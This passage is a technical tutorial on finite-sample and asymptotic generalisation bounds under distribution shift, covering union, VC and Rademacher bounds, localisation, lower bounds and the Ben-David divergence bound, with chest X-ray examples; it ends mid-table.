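# Finite-sample and asymptotic generalisation bounds under distribution shift

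## What a generalisation bound says and what distribution shift changes

A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how much worse a learned model can perform on new data than on its training data. Researchers have proved such bounds since the 1970s, and the classical ones rely on the assumption that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under distribution shift, the two distributions differ. Someone who deploys a model usually knows its error on data like its training data, but wants to know how it will perform on data from another place, a later year or a different group of people. How much they can conclude depends on the kind of guarantee they have and on how the two sets of data differ.

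Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then ran them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how well each classifier ranked patients using the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with a given finding gets a higher score than a random patient without it. For one of their two networks, the AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The NIH figures differ because each comparison uses only the findings that both sites label.) The cut-off scores transferred much less well than the rankings. With the same cut-off, the network caught 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford. Nobody could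 have predicted the changes in ranking or detection from the NIH test results.

### Risk and the two distributions

A model h takes an input, such as an X-ray, and returns a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the true label; in the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model is trained on data from the source distribution and then used on data from the target distribution. The risk R(h) is the average loss over a whole distribution, so every model has a source risk and a target risk. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss over a sample of n examples. We can compute the empirical risk from the sample, but not the risk itself, because that would require the entire distribution.

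The hypothesis class is the set of all models that the learner could output, such as every setting of the weights in a given neural network. Excess risk is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class attains on the same distribution. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the difference between risk and excess risk with an example in which every input has a 90% chance of the label +1. The best classifier always predicts +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example has a risk of about 0.18, however large the sample, so its excess risk is about 0.08 in any class that contains the best classifier. Distribution shift can change one quantity without the other. For example, blurrier images at a new hospital may raise the risk of every model in the class but leave the excess risk unchanged.

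### What can differ between source and target

An X-ray beam can cross the chest from back to front, as is usual for patients who can stand, or from front to back, as with a bedside machine. In the data of Chapagai and colleagues, 38.4% of the NIH test images are front-to-back, compared with 83.7% of the Stanford images with a recorded view and none of the Hanoi images. If nothing else differed, moving from NIH to Stanford would be a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of label to input stays the same. A given image would then be as likely to show oedema in one hospital as in the other.

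The density ratio is how many times as likely an input is under the target distribution as under the source. Here it is 83.7/38.4, about 2.2, for front-to-back images and 16.3/61.6, about 0.26, for back-to-front images. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), which credits Shimodaira with introducing covariate shift in 2000, also calls these ratios importance weights. A hypothetical model that errs on 10% of back-to-front images and 20% of front-to-back images has a source risk of 0.616 × 0.10 + 0.384 × 0.20, or about 13.8%. Multiplying each source loss by the density ratio of its input and averaging again gives the target risk, about 18.4%, without using any labels from Stanford.

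It does require overlap, meaning that every input possible under the target distribution must also be possible under the source. The view meets this condition when the source is NIH and the target is Hanoi. It fails in the opposite direction because NIH has a kind of image that Hanoi's data lack, and reweighting Hanoi's data cannot reveal a model's error on those images. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the condition has other names, including absolute continuity in measure theory and positivity in causal inference.

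Whole images differ in far more than the view. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and for 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network therefore assigned nearly all of Mount Sinai's images, and at most 12 of NIH's, to Mount Sinai. For a move from NIH to Mount Sinai, the density ratio on the images assigned to Mount Sinai averages 1,800 or more. Overlap may hold formally, but about a dozen NIH images would have to represent almost all of the Mount Sinai images.

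Concept shift is a change in how labels relate to inputs, and it can happen even if the patients do not change. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images, so the same image could receive different labels. Chapagai and colleagues consider the improvement in Hanoi consistent with cleaner labels there.

Some authors divide the cases more finely. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only when the input distribution stays the same. It adds prior probability shift, in which label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images that Zech and colleagues used. By Bayes' rule, this difference makes an ambiguous shadow more likely to be pneumonia at Mount Sinai. A change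 in label frequency alone therefore usually changes the probability of each label given the input.

It is often impossible to tell from the available data which kind of shift has occurred. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2022) study the common situation where only the source data have labels, and they warn that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically". According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the size of a concept shift is undefined where source inputs never fall, because the source distribution does not determine how labels relate to inputs there. The claim that "the concept has not changed" therefore has no clear meaning until overlap between source and target inputs is established.

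### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model

The simplest finite-sample guarantee concerns a single model that someone fixed before seeing the data. Draw n independent examples from a distribution, and let every loss lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to estimating the bias of a coin from repeated flips. The probability refers to the draw of the sample. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty gives an estimate that is off by more than the stated margin. That margin is 5.1 percentage points for the 720 X-rays in the Stanford test set and 2.5 for the 3,000 from Hanoi. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. The margin does not depend on the size of the model or the shape of the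 distribution.

The inequality is therefore useful under shift whenever labelled target data exist. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed a commercial sepsis prediction model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past records before the study data were collected, but the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. The researchers advise hospitals to validate the model locally, and Hoeffding's inequality supports this advice. Because the model is fixed and the sample comes from the target, the inequality bounds the target risk without any assumption about how the hospitals differ, provided later patients resemble the sampled ones.

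The inequality fails for a model chosen using the same data. If 1,000 models guess yes or no at random on a test of 20 questions, each has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so about 20 of them will. Picking the top scorer then gives a measured error of 25% or less for a model whose risk is 50%. Only a small set of samples is misleading for any one model, but that set differs between models, and training selects the model with the lowest error on the sample at hand.

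Seldin gives an extreme example of this, a classifier that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n of them, and the hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses. Its risk is therefore at least 1/4, while its empirical risk is zero. The standard fix is uniform convergence, which requires empirical risk to be close to risk for every model in the class at once, including the one the learner picks. This requires a wider margin, which for a finite class comes from the union bound, under which the chance that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances.

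Even a perfect repair leaves the shift untouched. A model's target risk splits exactly into three terms:

target risk = empirical risk on the source + (source risk − empirical risk on the source) + (target risk − source risk).

Hoeffding's inequality and uniform convergence bound the first bracket, which shrinks as the source sample grows. The second bracket does not depend on n. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Another decade of newspapers would improve the estimate of the model's error on newspapers, but would not reduce the gap between that error and its error on Twitter. Theorems for shifted data must control the second bracket in another way, such as with a distance between the distributions or a limit on the density ratio.

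### Finite-sample bounds and three meanings of "asymptotic"

A finite-sample bound holds with a stated probability at a given sample size. An asymptotic statement describes what happens as the sample size grows without limit, though the term "asymptotic" covers limits that have little in common.

| Kind of statement | What grows | Which distributions | Which models | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
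| Finite-sample bound from uniform convergence | Nothing; it holds at each n | All, with the same formula | Every model in the class at once | An upper limit on risk |
| Fixed-model asymptotics | The sample | One at a time | The learned one | An approximation to its excess risk |
| Proportional asymptotics | Sample, input dimension and model size, in fixed ratios | A family that the theorist specifies | The learned one | A formula for its risk in the limit |
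| Learning rate for one distribution | The sample | Each one, with its own constants | The learned one | The speed at which error falls |

Fixed-model asymptotics keeps the model the same, for example a regression with 20 coefficients, while the number of examples grows. The coefficients settle near their best values, and the theory describes how much they still vary. This gives an approximate equality, which can be much more precise than an upper bound. But we cannot tell from the asymptotic result alone whether 720 examples are enough for the approximation to be good.

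Proportional asymptotics suits models that are large relative to their data. A model with 500 parameters and 1,000 examples has half a parameter per example. The proportional limit keeps that ratio at one half as both numbers grow, whereas a limit that holds the model fixed sends it to zero and so loses the feature that matters most. But the proportional limit requires detailed assumptions about the data, often including the distribution of the inputs.

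*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the classical uniform rates, where one error curve must bound the error for every distribution, with universal rates, where the constants may depend on the distribution. The setting is realisable, meaning that the class contains models with error arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a learner might start with a wrong model that errs on a fraction ε of inputs, and switch to the correct one as soon as a training example exposes a mistake. Its expected error after n examples is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. For any fixed ε this falls exponentially, and for ε = 0.1 and n = 100 it is about 0.000003. But the ε that gives the largest error changes with n. It is about 0.01 at 100 examples, with an expected error of 0.0037, and about 0.001 at 1,000 examples, with an error of 0.00037. The worst-case error therefore falls only in proportion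 to 1/n, although no single distribution produces a curve of that shape. Bousquet and colleagues object that the classical theory captures the upper envelope of the learning curves, while a practitioner with one source of data observes one curve.

### Vacuous, loose and tight bounds

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the worst possible error, since it then rules nothing out. For the share of wrong answers, the worst possible error is 1, which is the threshold Breitholtz and Johansson use. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, also count a bound as vacuous if it is no lower than the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels. The two conventions can disagree. In the birthday problem with 100 sampled students and δ = 0.05, the union bound gives an upper limit of 0.84 on the risk of the learned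 rule, which is vacuous by the second convention but not by the first.

A loose bound lies well above the true risk but still excludes some error rates, which may be enough for a decision. If a hospital can tolerate an error of 30%, a bound of 25% is enough even when the true error is 4%. Looseness is a serious problem when comparing two models or explaining why one of them works, because the gap between the bound and the true risk can be larger than the difference being studied.

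Gastpar and colleagues call a bound tight if it is close to the true risk with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every combination of distribution and learning algorithm. They prove that bounds for large models cannot be uniformly tight. Their theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. When the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, any formula that uses only the training set and the learned model misjudges the risk by about 1/8 or more for some combinations of distribution and algorithm, and they show that such failures are common. The theorem does not apply to estimates from a separate validation set, because the model is fixed before it is tested on this new data and Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds.

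A bound can also be exactly right for the worst distribution and far too high for the one at hand. In the example of the learner with one wrong model, the worst-case value at 1,000 examples is 0.00037. That is the true expected error when ε is about 0.001, but when ε is 0.1 the true value is below 10⁻⁴⁶. Because some distribution attains the worst-case value, only an assumption that excludes that distribution can lower it. Shift adds a second worst case, over targets, because a bound that depends only on how far the target lies from the source must hold for the most harmful target at that distance. If Stanford and Hanoi had been equally far from NIH, such a bound would have given both the same allowance for harm, though the network ranked patients worse at one and better at the other.

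## Theorems for one distribution: the union bound, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The classical theorems establish uniform convergence using a measure of the hypothesis class's size. This measure can be the number of models in the class, the number of ways those models can label a sample, or how well they can fit random signs. The theorems bound only the gap between source risk and empirical risk, so any harm from distribution shift is additional.

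### The union bound for a finite class

Take N models, all fixed before anyone sees the data. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that empirical risk misses the risk by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Call such a miss a bad event. Under the union bound, the chance that at least one of the N bad events occurs is at most 2N·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

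|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The argument needs no assumption about how the models resemble each other or how the learner chooses among them. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that ln N is also, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to specify one model in the class.

The margin also bounds excess risk. Suppose the learner returns the model with the lowest empirical risk. Its risk is at most its empirical risk plus the margin. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best model in the class. The best model's empirical risk is at most its risk plus the margin. The excess risk is therefore at most twice the margin.

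With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margins are as follows.

| Hypothesis class | ln N | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 0 | 0.014 |
| 100 candidates | 4.6 | 0.020 |
| All settings of ten 32-bit parameters | 222 | 0.106 |
| All settings of a million 32-bit parameters | 22.2 million | 33 |

The last margin is vacuous. Each 32-bit parameter adds about 22 to ln N, so the margin reaches 1 at about 900 parameters. Bringing the million-parameter margin down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

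For modest numbers of models, though, the union bound widens the margin only a little, because the margin depends on N only through its logarithm. An analyst who compares a million models on the same 10,000 labelled examples gets a margin of 0.030, about twice the margin for a single model. The margin can be narrower if the analyst can guess in advance which models are likely to perform best. Bousquet and colleagues give each model a weight p(h), chosen before seeing the data, with the weights summing to 1. They allow each model's bad event a probability of δ·p(h) instead of δ/N, which replaces ln N with ln(1/p(h)). A model with half of the total weight gets a margin of 0.015, even if infinitely many other models share the rest.

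The union bound is also nearly exact when the bad events are rare and independent. Kakade shows in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities* that if their probabilities sum to s, at least one occurs with probability at least s − s²/2. For s = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.04875, so the union bound overstates the probability by less than 3%.

### Counting labellings instead of models

A class with real-valued parameters contains infinitely many models, which makes ln N infinite. But many of them behave identically on any given sample. *Statistical Machine Learning* (Lampert, 2018) gives the example of rules that answer "yes" when a number exceeds some cutoff. No such rule can answer "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger, so on 10,000 different numbers the infinitely many cutoffs produce only 10,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. The growth function Π(n) is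 the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on n points.

Π(n) cannot simply replace N, because two models that agree on the whole sample can still have different risks. The standard proof solves this problem by using a hypothetical second sample of n examples, called the ghost sample.

1. Suppose that some model's risk exceeds its empirical risk by t. Its error rate on the ghost sample then lies within t/2 of its risk at least half the time, provided nt² ≥ 2. The chance that such a model exists is therefore at most twice the chance that some model's error rates on the two samples differ by at least t/2.
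2. Those two error rates depend only on how a model labels 2n points. There are at most Π(2n) possibilities.
3. Fix the 2n points and divide them at random into two samples, which is how *A second look at the theory of generalization* presents the step. For any one labelling, a version of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a difference of t/2 or more to e^(−nt²/8). The union bound multiplies this by Π(2n).

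The result, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 8(ln Π(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

The ghost-sample argument replaces the factor of 1/2 in the finite-class bound with 8, which makes the margin four times as large for the same count.

The growth function is hard to work out for most classes, but the VC dimension d is often easy. Linear classifiers with k features have VC dimension k + 1. The number of parameters is not always a good guide to the VC dimension. The classifiers that return the sign of sin(tx) have one parameter, t, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any labelling of suitably placed points.

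Sauer's lemma connects the VC dimension to the growth function. For n ≥ d,

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For the cutoff rule, d is 1 and the sum is 1 + n, which is exactly the right count. In general, the number of labellings doubles with each new point until n reaches d, and from then on it grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Substituting the lemma into the previous inequality gives the VC bound:

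R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 8(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)) / n ).

A linear classifier with ten features has d = 11. By Sauer's lemma, such classifiers can produce at most about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of the roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible labellings of 20,000 points. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.28. Other proofs give the same kind of bound with smaller constants. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) uses a version that gives about 0.20, and Lampert's version gives 0.14.

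Counting the models directly gives a smaller margin than any of these bounds. A computer that stores the classifier's 11 parameters as 32-bit numbers can represent only 2³⁵² models, so the finite-class bound gives a margin of 0.11. This count is vastly larger than the number of labellings in the VC bound, but the finite-class bound avoids the looseness introduced by the ghost sample. The VC bound, however, does not depend on numerical precision. With 64-bit parameters the direct count gives 0.16, which is worse than Lampert's version, and with real-valued parameters it gives no bound.

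### Random signs and Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension is a property of the class alone, whereas Rademacher complexity also depends on the sample. Let the predictions be +1 or −1, and toss a fair coin for each example to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ. The Rademacher complexity of the class H on that sample is

Rad(H) = average over the signs of max over h in H of (1/n)·Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

A class with a single model has Rademacher complexity 0, because a fixed set of predictions matches random signs only half the time on average. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity 1. Bousquet and colleagues show that the complexity can be calculated from the error rate on random labels. If the best-fitting model in the class gets 45% of random labels wrong on average, the complexity is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. One could therefore estimate it by training on random labels, recording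 the error, and averaging over many repeats. Lecture slides from Brown University, *Rademacher Complexity*, nonetheless describe it as hard to compute. Finding the best-fitting model is hard for many classes, and a training method that misses the best fit will give too low an estimate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H) + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ).

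The last term is 0.027 in the example with 10,000 examples. Everything on the right can in principle come from the sample.

The proof uses symmetrisation, which again involves a ghost sample. It starts with the largest gap between risk and empirical risk across the class, averaged over possible samples. Each model's risk equals its average error on the ghost sample. Picking the worst model separately for each ghost sample, instead of once for all of them, can only enlarge the gap. The two samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other makes no difference on average. A random sign can therefore multiply each pair's difference in loss. Splitting the sum between the two samples leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity of the losses. For right-or-wrong losses this is half the complexity of the predictions, so the two copies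 add up to the average of Rad(H) over samples. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to more general functions of independent examples, then shows that both the largest gap and the complexity on the actual sample are probably close to their averages.

For a finite class, Massart's lemma limits the complexity to √(2 ln N / n). Replacing N with Π(n) and applying Sauer's lemma gives a VC bound, which is how Lampert gets smaller constants. But the complexity on a particular sample can be much lower than this limit. Suppose all 10,000 examples fall on 11 points that the ten-feature linear classifier can label in every possible way, with about 909 examples on each. The sum of 909 random signs is typically about 24 away from zero, so the complexity is 11 × 24/10,000, or 0.026. The margin is then 0.054, about a fifth of the 0.28 from the VC bound above.

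Rademacher complexity also need not depend on the number of parameters. Lampert considers linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, applied to inputs of length at most L. Their complexity is at most BL/√n for any number of features. For B = 5, L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the resulting margin is 0.11. However, the bound replaces the training error with the hinge loss, which also penalises correct predictions that lie too close to the decision boundary. Rademacher complexity doesn't give this benefit for a network that can fit random labels perfectly, since the network's complexity is 1.

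Chaining, a finer argument, removes the logarithm of n from the VC bound. It approximates each model in the class by one of a few representatives, then refines the approximation at successively finer scales, applying the union bound at each scale. Finer scales have more possible corrections, but the corrections are smaller. For a class of VC dimension d, this gives a complexity of at most C√(d/n), where the constant C does not depend on the class or the distribution. In the ten-feature example, the logarithm had contributed a factor of almost 3, but C is unspecified and could easily cancel the gain from removing it.

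Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, extended the C√(d/n) result to models that are undefined on some inputs and count as wrong there, such as a linear classifier that makes no prediction near its boundary. In this setting a small complexity no longer guarantees uniform convergence, and choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk can fail, so Zou constructed a different learning algorithm to get the same rate.

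### Five sources of slack

These margins can exceed the true gap for five separate reasons, and a remedy for one may leave the others in place.

The union bound is loose when bad events overlap. Two rules with cutoffs at 0.500 and 0.501 disagree on few inputs, so a sample that misrepresents one usually misrepresents the other, and the union bound counts that sample twice. Lampert calls the bound "usually overly pessimistic" for this reason. With 100 identical models, the true chance of a bad event is a hundredth of what the union bound allows for. Because of the logarithm, this adds only 0.006 to the margin for 100 models, but the effect can be much larger for large classes. For example, ten 32-bit parameters have 2³²⁰ settings. If all of these models agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 examples, the finite-class margin is still 0.106. The shared predictions average out against random signs, and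 the other 100 examples can add at most 100/10,000 to the Rademacher complexity, so it is at most 0.010 and the margin falls to 0.037.

The bounds also cover models that the learner never picks. A class of linear classifiers includes many that are wrong on at least half of all inputs, and a learner that minimises training error will not return them if it has anything better. Rademacher complexity does not help here, because it measures the largest gap over the whole class, and that gap may belong to an irrelevant model. It does measure the gap well, since the upper and lower bounds that Bousquet and colleagues give on the average largest gap differ only by a constant factor and a term of order 1/√n. *New Approaches to Statistical Learning Theory* likewise warns that bounds may be loose even with a good measure of the size of the class.

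Hoeffding's inequality ignores variance, so it gives the same margin for a model that is wrong half the time as for one that is wrong 1% of the time. On 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the empirical risk is 0.005 for the first model and 0.001 for the second. The course notes *Learning Theory* plot the inequality against the true probability of a miss for error rates of 0.5 and 0.1.

The VC bound holds for the worst distribution of inputs because it uses the largest number of labellings that any set of points allows, even if real data never look like that. Bousquet and colleagues describe a version that averages the number of labellings over samples from the actual distribution, but calculating that average requires knowing the distribution. Rademacher complexity avoids this problem by using the sample itself, as in the example with 11 points.

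Finally, proofs introduce constants that are larger than any distribution requires. The three versions of the VC bound for the ten-feature classifier range from 0.14 to 0.28, although all three are for the same class, sample size and confidence level. The choice of constants can therefore matter as much as a fourfold increase in data.

### Small risks, localisation and the 1/n regime

The margins so far shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They can shrink much faster when some model fits the data perfectly. A model with a risk above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a finite class with zero training error has a risk of at most

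(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For ten 32-bit parameters and 10,000 examples, this is 0.022 instead of 0.106. Four times as much data would divide it by four and the earlier margin by two.

Bernstein's inequality covers the cases in between, because it takes the variance into account. For one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2R(h)·ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2 ln(1/δ) / 3n.

If the risk is 1%, the margin is 0.0026 for 10,000 examples, while the corresponding one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.012. Combining a variance-sensitive inequality with the VC argument gives a guarantee for the learned model. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, state it in terms of τ, the lowest risk in the class. Leaving out constants and the dependence on δ, the excess risk is at most of order

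√( τ·d·ln(1/τ) / n ) + d·ln(n/d) / n.

If we also ignore logarithms, the two terms are equal when n = d/τ, which is 1,100 examples for d = 11 and τ = 0.01. The bound falls roughly like 1/n up to that sample size and roughly like 1/√n beyond it, unless some model in the class is perfect, in which case the 1/n rate continues.

Localisation measures the complexity of a class without the models that the learner never picks. In *Local Rademacher Complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) observe that the complexity of a whole class can never give a rate better than 1/√n, because the class includes models with large errors. They restrict the class to models whose losses have a variance of at most about r, and find the value r* at which r equals the complexity of the restricted class.

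For a VC class, the local complexity is at most a constant times √(r·d·ln n / n). With the constant set to 1 for illustration and r = 1, which admits every model, this limit is 0.10 for the ten-feature classifier with 10,000 examples. Restricting the class to r = 0.10 lowers the limit to 0.032, restricting it again to r = 0.032 gives 0.018, and further rounds converge on r* = d·ln n / n, or about 0.010. Since r* replaces the square root of a similar quantity, the rate improves from about 1/√n to about 1/n.

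The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues then states that, for right-or-wrong losses and any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ (K/(K − 1))·R̂(h) + c₁K·r* + (11 + c₂K)·ln(1/δ) / n.

In the first version of the theorem, c₁ is 704 and c₂ is 26. In the second, which uses the r* of a slightly larger class, they are 6 and 5. With 10,000 examples, K = 2 and r* = 0.010, the terms after the empirical risk add up to about 14 in the first version and 0.13 in the second. The empirical risk is also multiplied by 2, so localisation gains almost nothing over Lampert's VC bound at this sample size. With a million examples, the better rate outweighs the constants, and the same calculation gives 0.002 in the second version, compared with 0.034 from the VC bound with the factor of 8.

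Doubling the empirical risk is harmless when it is close to zero but not when the labels are noisy. A faster rate for the excess risk is still possible under noise if inputs with nearly 50/50 labels are rare. Tsybakov's condition measures how rare they are with a number α between 0 and 1. If the best possible classifier also belongs to the class, the excess risk falls roughly like n^(−1/(2−α)), which is 1/√n for α = 0, n^(−2/3) for α = 1/2 and 1/n for α = 1. According to Bousquet and colleagues, there is in general no way to estimate α from data, so a practitioner usually cannot tell which rate applies.

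| Source of slack | Rademacher complexity | Bernstein-type inequality | Local Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping bad events | Removes most of it | Leaves it | Removes most of it |
| Models the learner never picks | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes much of it |
| Neglect of small variance | Leaves it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Worst distribution of inputs | Removes it if the value comes from the sample | Leaves it | Removes it if r* comes from the sample |
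| Loose constants | Leaves them | Leaves them | Often makes them worse |

### Why the worst-case rate cannot improve

Despite this slack, no theorem that holds for every distribution can improve on a rate of √(d/n), which is the VC bound's rate without the logarithm, because some distributions are that hard to learn from.

This example again uses the 11 points that the ten-feature classifier can label in every way. At each point, a coin toss decides whether the label +1 has probability 0.517 or 0.483. The best classifier predicts the likelier label at every point, and the learner must infer that label from the data. With 10,000 examples, there are about 909 labels per point. The observed share of +1 labels then has a standard deviation of 0.017, which is as large as the gap between either probability and 0.5. A majority vote therefore gets the likelier label wrong about 16% of the time, and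 no other method does better on average over the coin tosses. Each mistake adds 0.033 to the error rate at that point, so the expected excess risk is about 0.16 × 0.033, or 0.005. Every learning algorithm has at least this expected excess risk for at least one of the 2,048 possible outcomes of the tosses.

For other values of d and n, the same construction gives an expected excess risk of about 0.16·√(d/n). Hanneke and colleagues give the general lower bound when the lowest risk in the class is τ. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which the excess risk is at least of order √(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least δ. Both regimes therefore have matching lower bounds. Guaranteeing an excess risk of at most ε takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples in general, and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε if some model in the class is perfect.

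"Optimal" here refers only to how the bound depends on n, d and δ. For the ten-feature classifier with 10,000 examples, the VC upper bounds on the excess risk range from 0.16 to 0.29, depending on the constants. They are 30 to 55 times the coin-toss lower bound of 0.005. The true worst-case excess risk lies between the upper and lower bounds.

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard learning method, is not optimal in every regime. When some model in the class is perfect, the method's worst-case risk contains an extra factor of ln(n/d), which *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes as unavoidable for this method. Learners that may return a model from outside the class can avoid the factor, for example by taking a majority vote of several trained classifiers. When the lowest risk τ in the class is small but not zero, Hanneke and colleagues prove that every learner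 restricted to the class loses a factor of √ln(1/τ) in the worst case, which is about 2 for τ = 0.01.

Their remedy uses the overlap between bad events. If all the near-best models agree on almost every input, the union bound over them tightens and the extra factor disappears. If two of them disagree often, the algorithm sets aside the inputs on which they disagree and learns a separate rule for those. The best achievable error on the remaining inputs is lower.

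The coin-toss argument relies on noisy labels, but giving each input a single correct label does not in general restore the faster 1/n regime. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, discuss a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner, who showed that for every d, some class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² examples even without noise. The correct labelling can lie outside the class and be so irregular that it is as unpredictable as coin tosses on inputs the learner has not yet seen.

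The number of examples needed in this setting depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its models can disagree. If the diameter is finite, a learner can memorise enough of the disputed inputs to need only roughly 1/ε examples, multiplied by a factor that grows with the diameter. Ben-David and colleagues reduced that factor from the diameter to about its cube root, for a fixed VC dimension and confidence level. Two linear classifiers on real-valued inputs can disagree on infinitely many points, so learning them still takes at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples in the worst case, even with noise-free labels.

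## Theorems for shifted data: what more source data cannot remove

More source data cannot close the gap between source risk and target risk. Theorems account for this gap in two main ways. Additive bounds include a penalty for the shift that is the same at every sample size. Multiplicative bounds enlarge the sampling error instead, so more data is needed but the shift adds no error that remains as the sample grows. Multiplicative bounds need stronger assumptions, above all overlap between the source and target distributions.

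### The divergence bound, term by term

Two hypothetical models diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. One uses a shadow in the lung, and the other uses a mark that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. At the source hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia, and both signs appear in exactly those patients. At the target hospital, the shadow is just as reliable, but the mark appears at random on half of the images. The model that uses the mark therefore has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 0.5. Each model predicts pneumonia for half of the patients at both hospitals, but the two models never disagree at the source and disagree half the time at the target.

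Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, build their bound on such disagreements. The divergence D is the largest change in how often two models in the class disagree:

D = max over h, h′ in H of | P_source(h ≠ h′) − P_target(h ≠ h′) |.

In the X-ray example, D, which the paper writes as half of the HΔH-divergence, is 0.5. The 2007 version of the bound, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, instead used the change in how often a single model outputs "yes". That change is zero for both X-ray models, so the 2007 formula would wrongly give 0 as the upper limit on the second model's target risk.

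The bound also needs the joint error λ, the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single model in the class attains. We call that model h*. The proof has three steps.

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target risk of h is therefore at most the target risk of h* plus the target rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of D, the target rate of disagreement is at most the source rate plus D.
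3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The source rate of disagreement is therefore at most the sum of their source risks.

Adding these up gives, for every model h in the class,

target risk of h ≤ source risk of h + D + λ.

To use the bound, we have to replace the source risk and D with estimates from samples, and each replacement adds a margin.

| Term | What more data do to it | What it takes to estimate it |
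|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk on the source | It settles at the source risk | Labelled source examples |
| Margin for the source risk | Labelled source examples shrink it | Nothing; a formula gives it |
| Estimated divergence | It settles at D | Unlabelled inputs from both distributions |
| Margin for the divergence | Unlabelled inputs from both distributions shrink it | Nothing; a formula gives it |
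| Joint error λ | Nothing | Labelled examples from both distributions |

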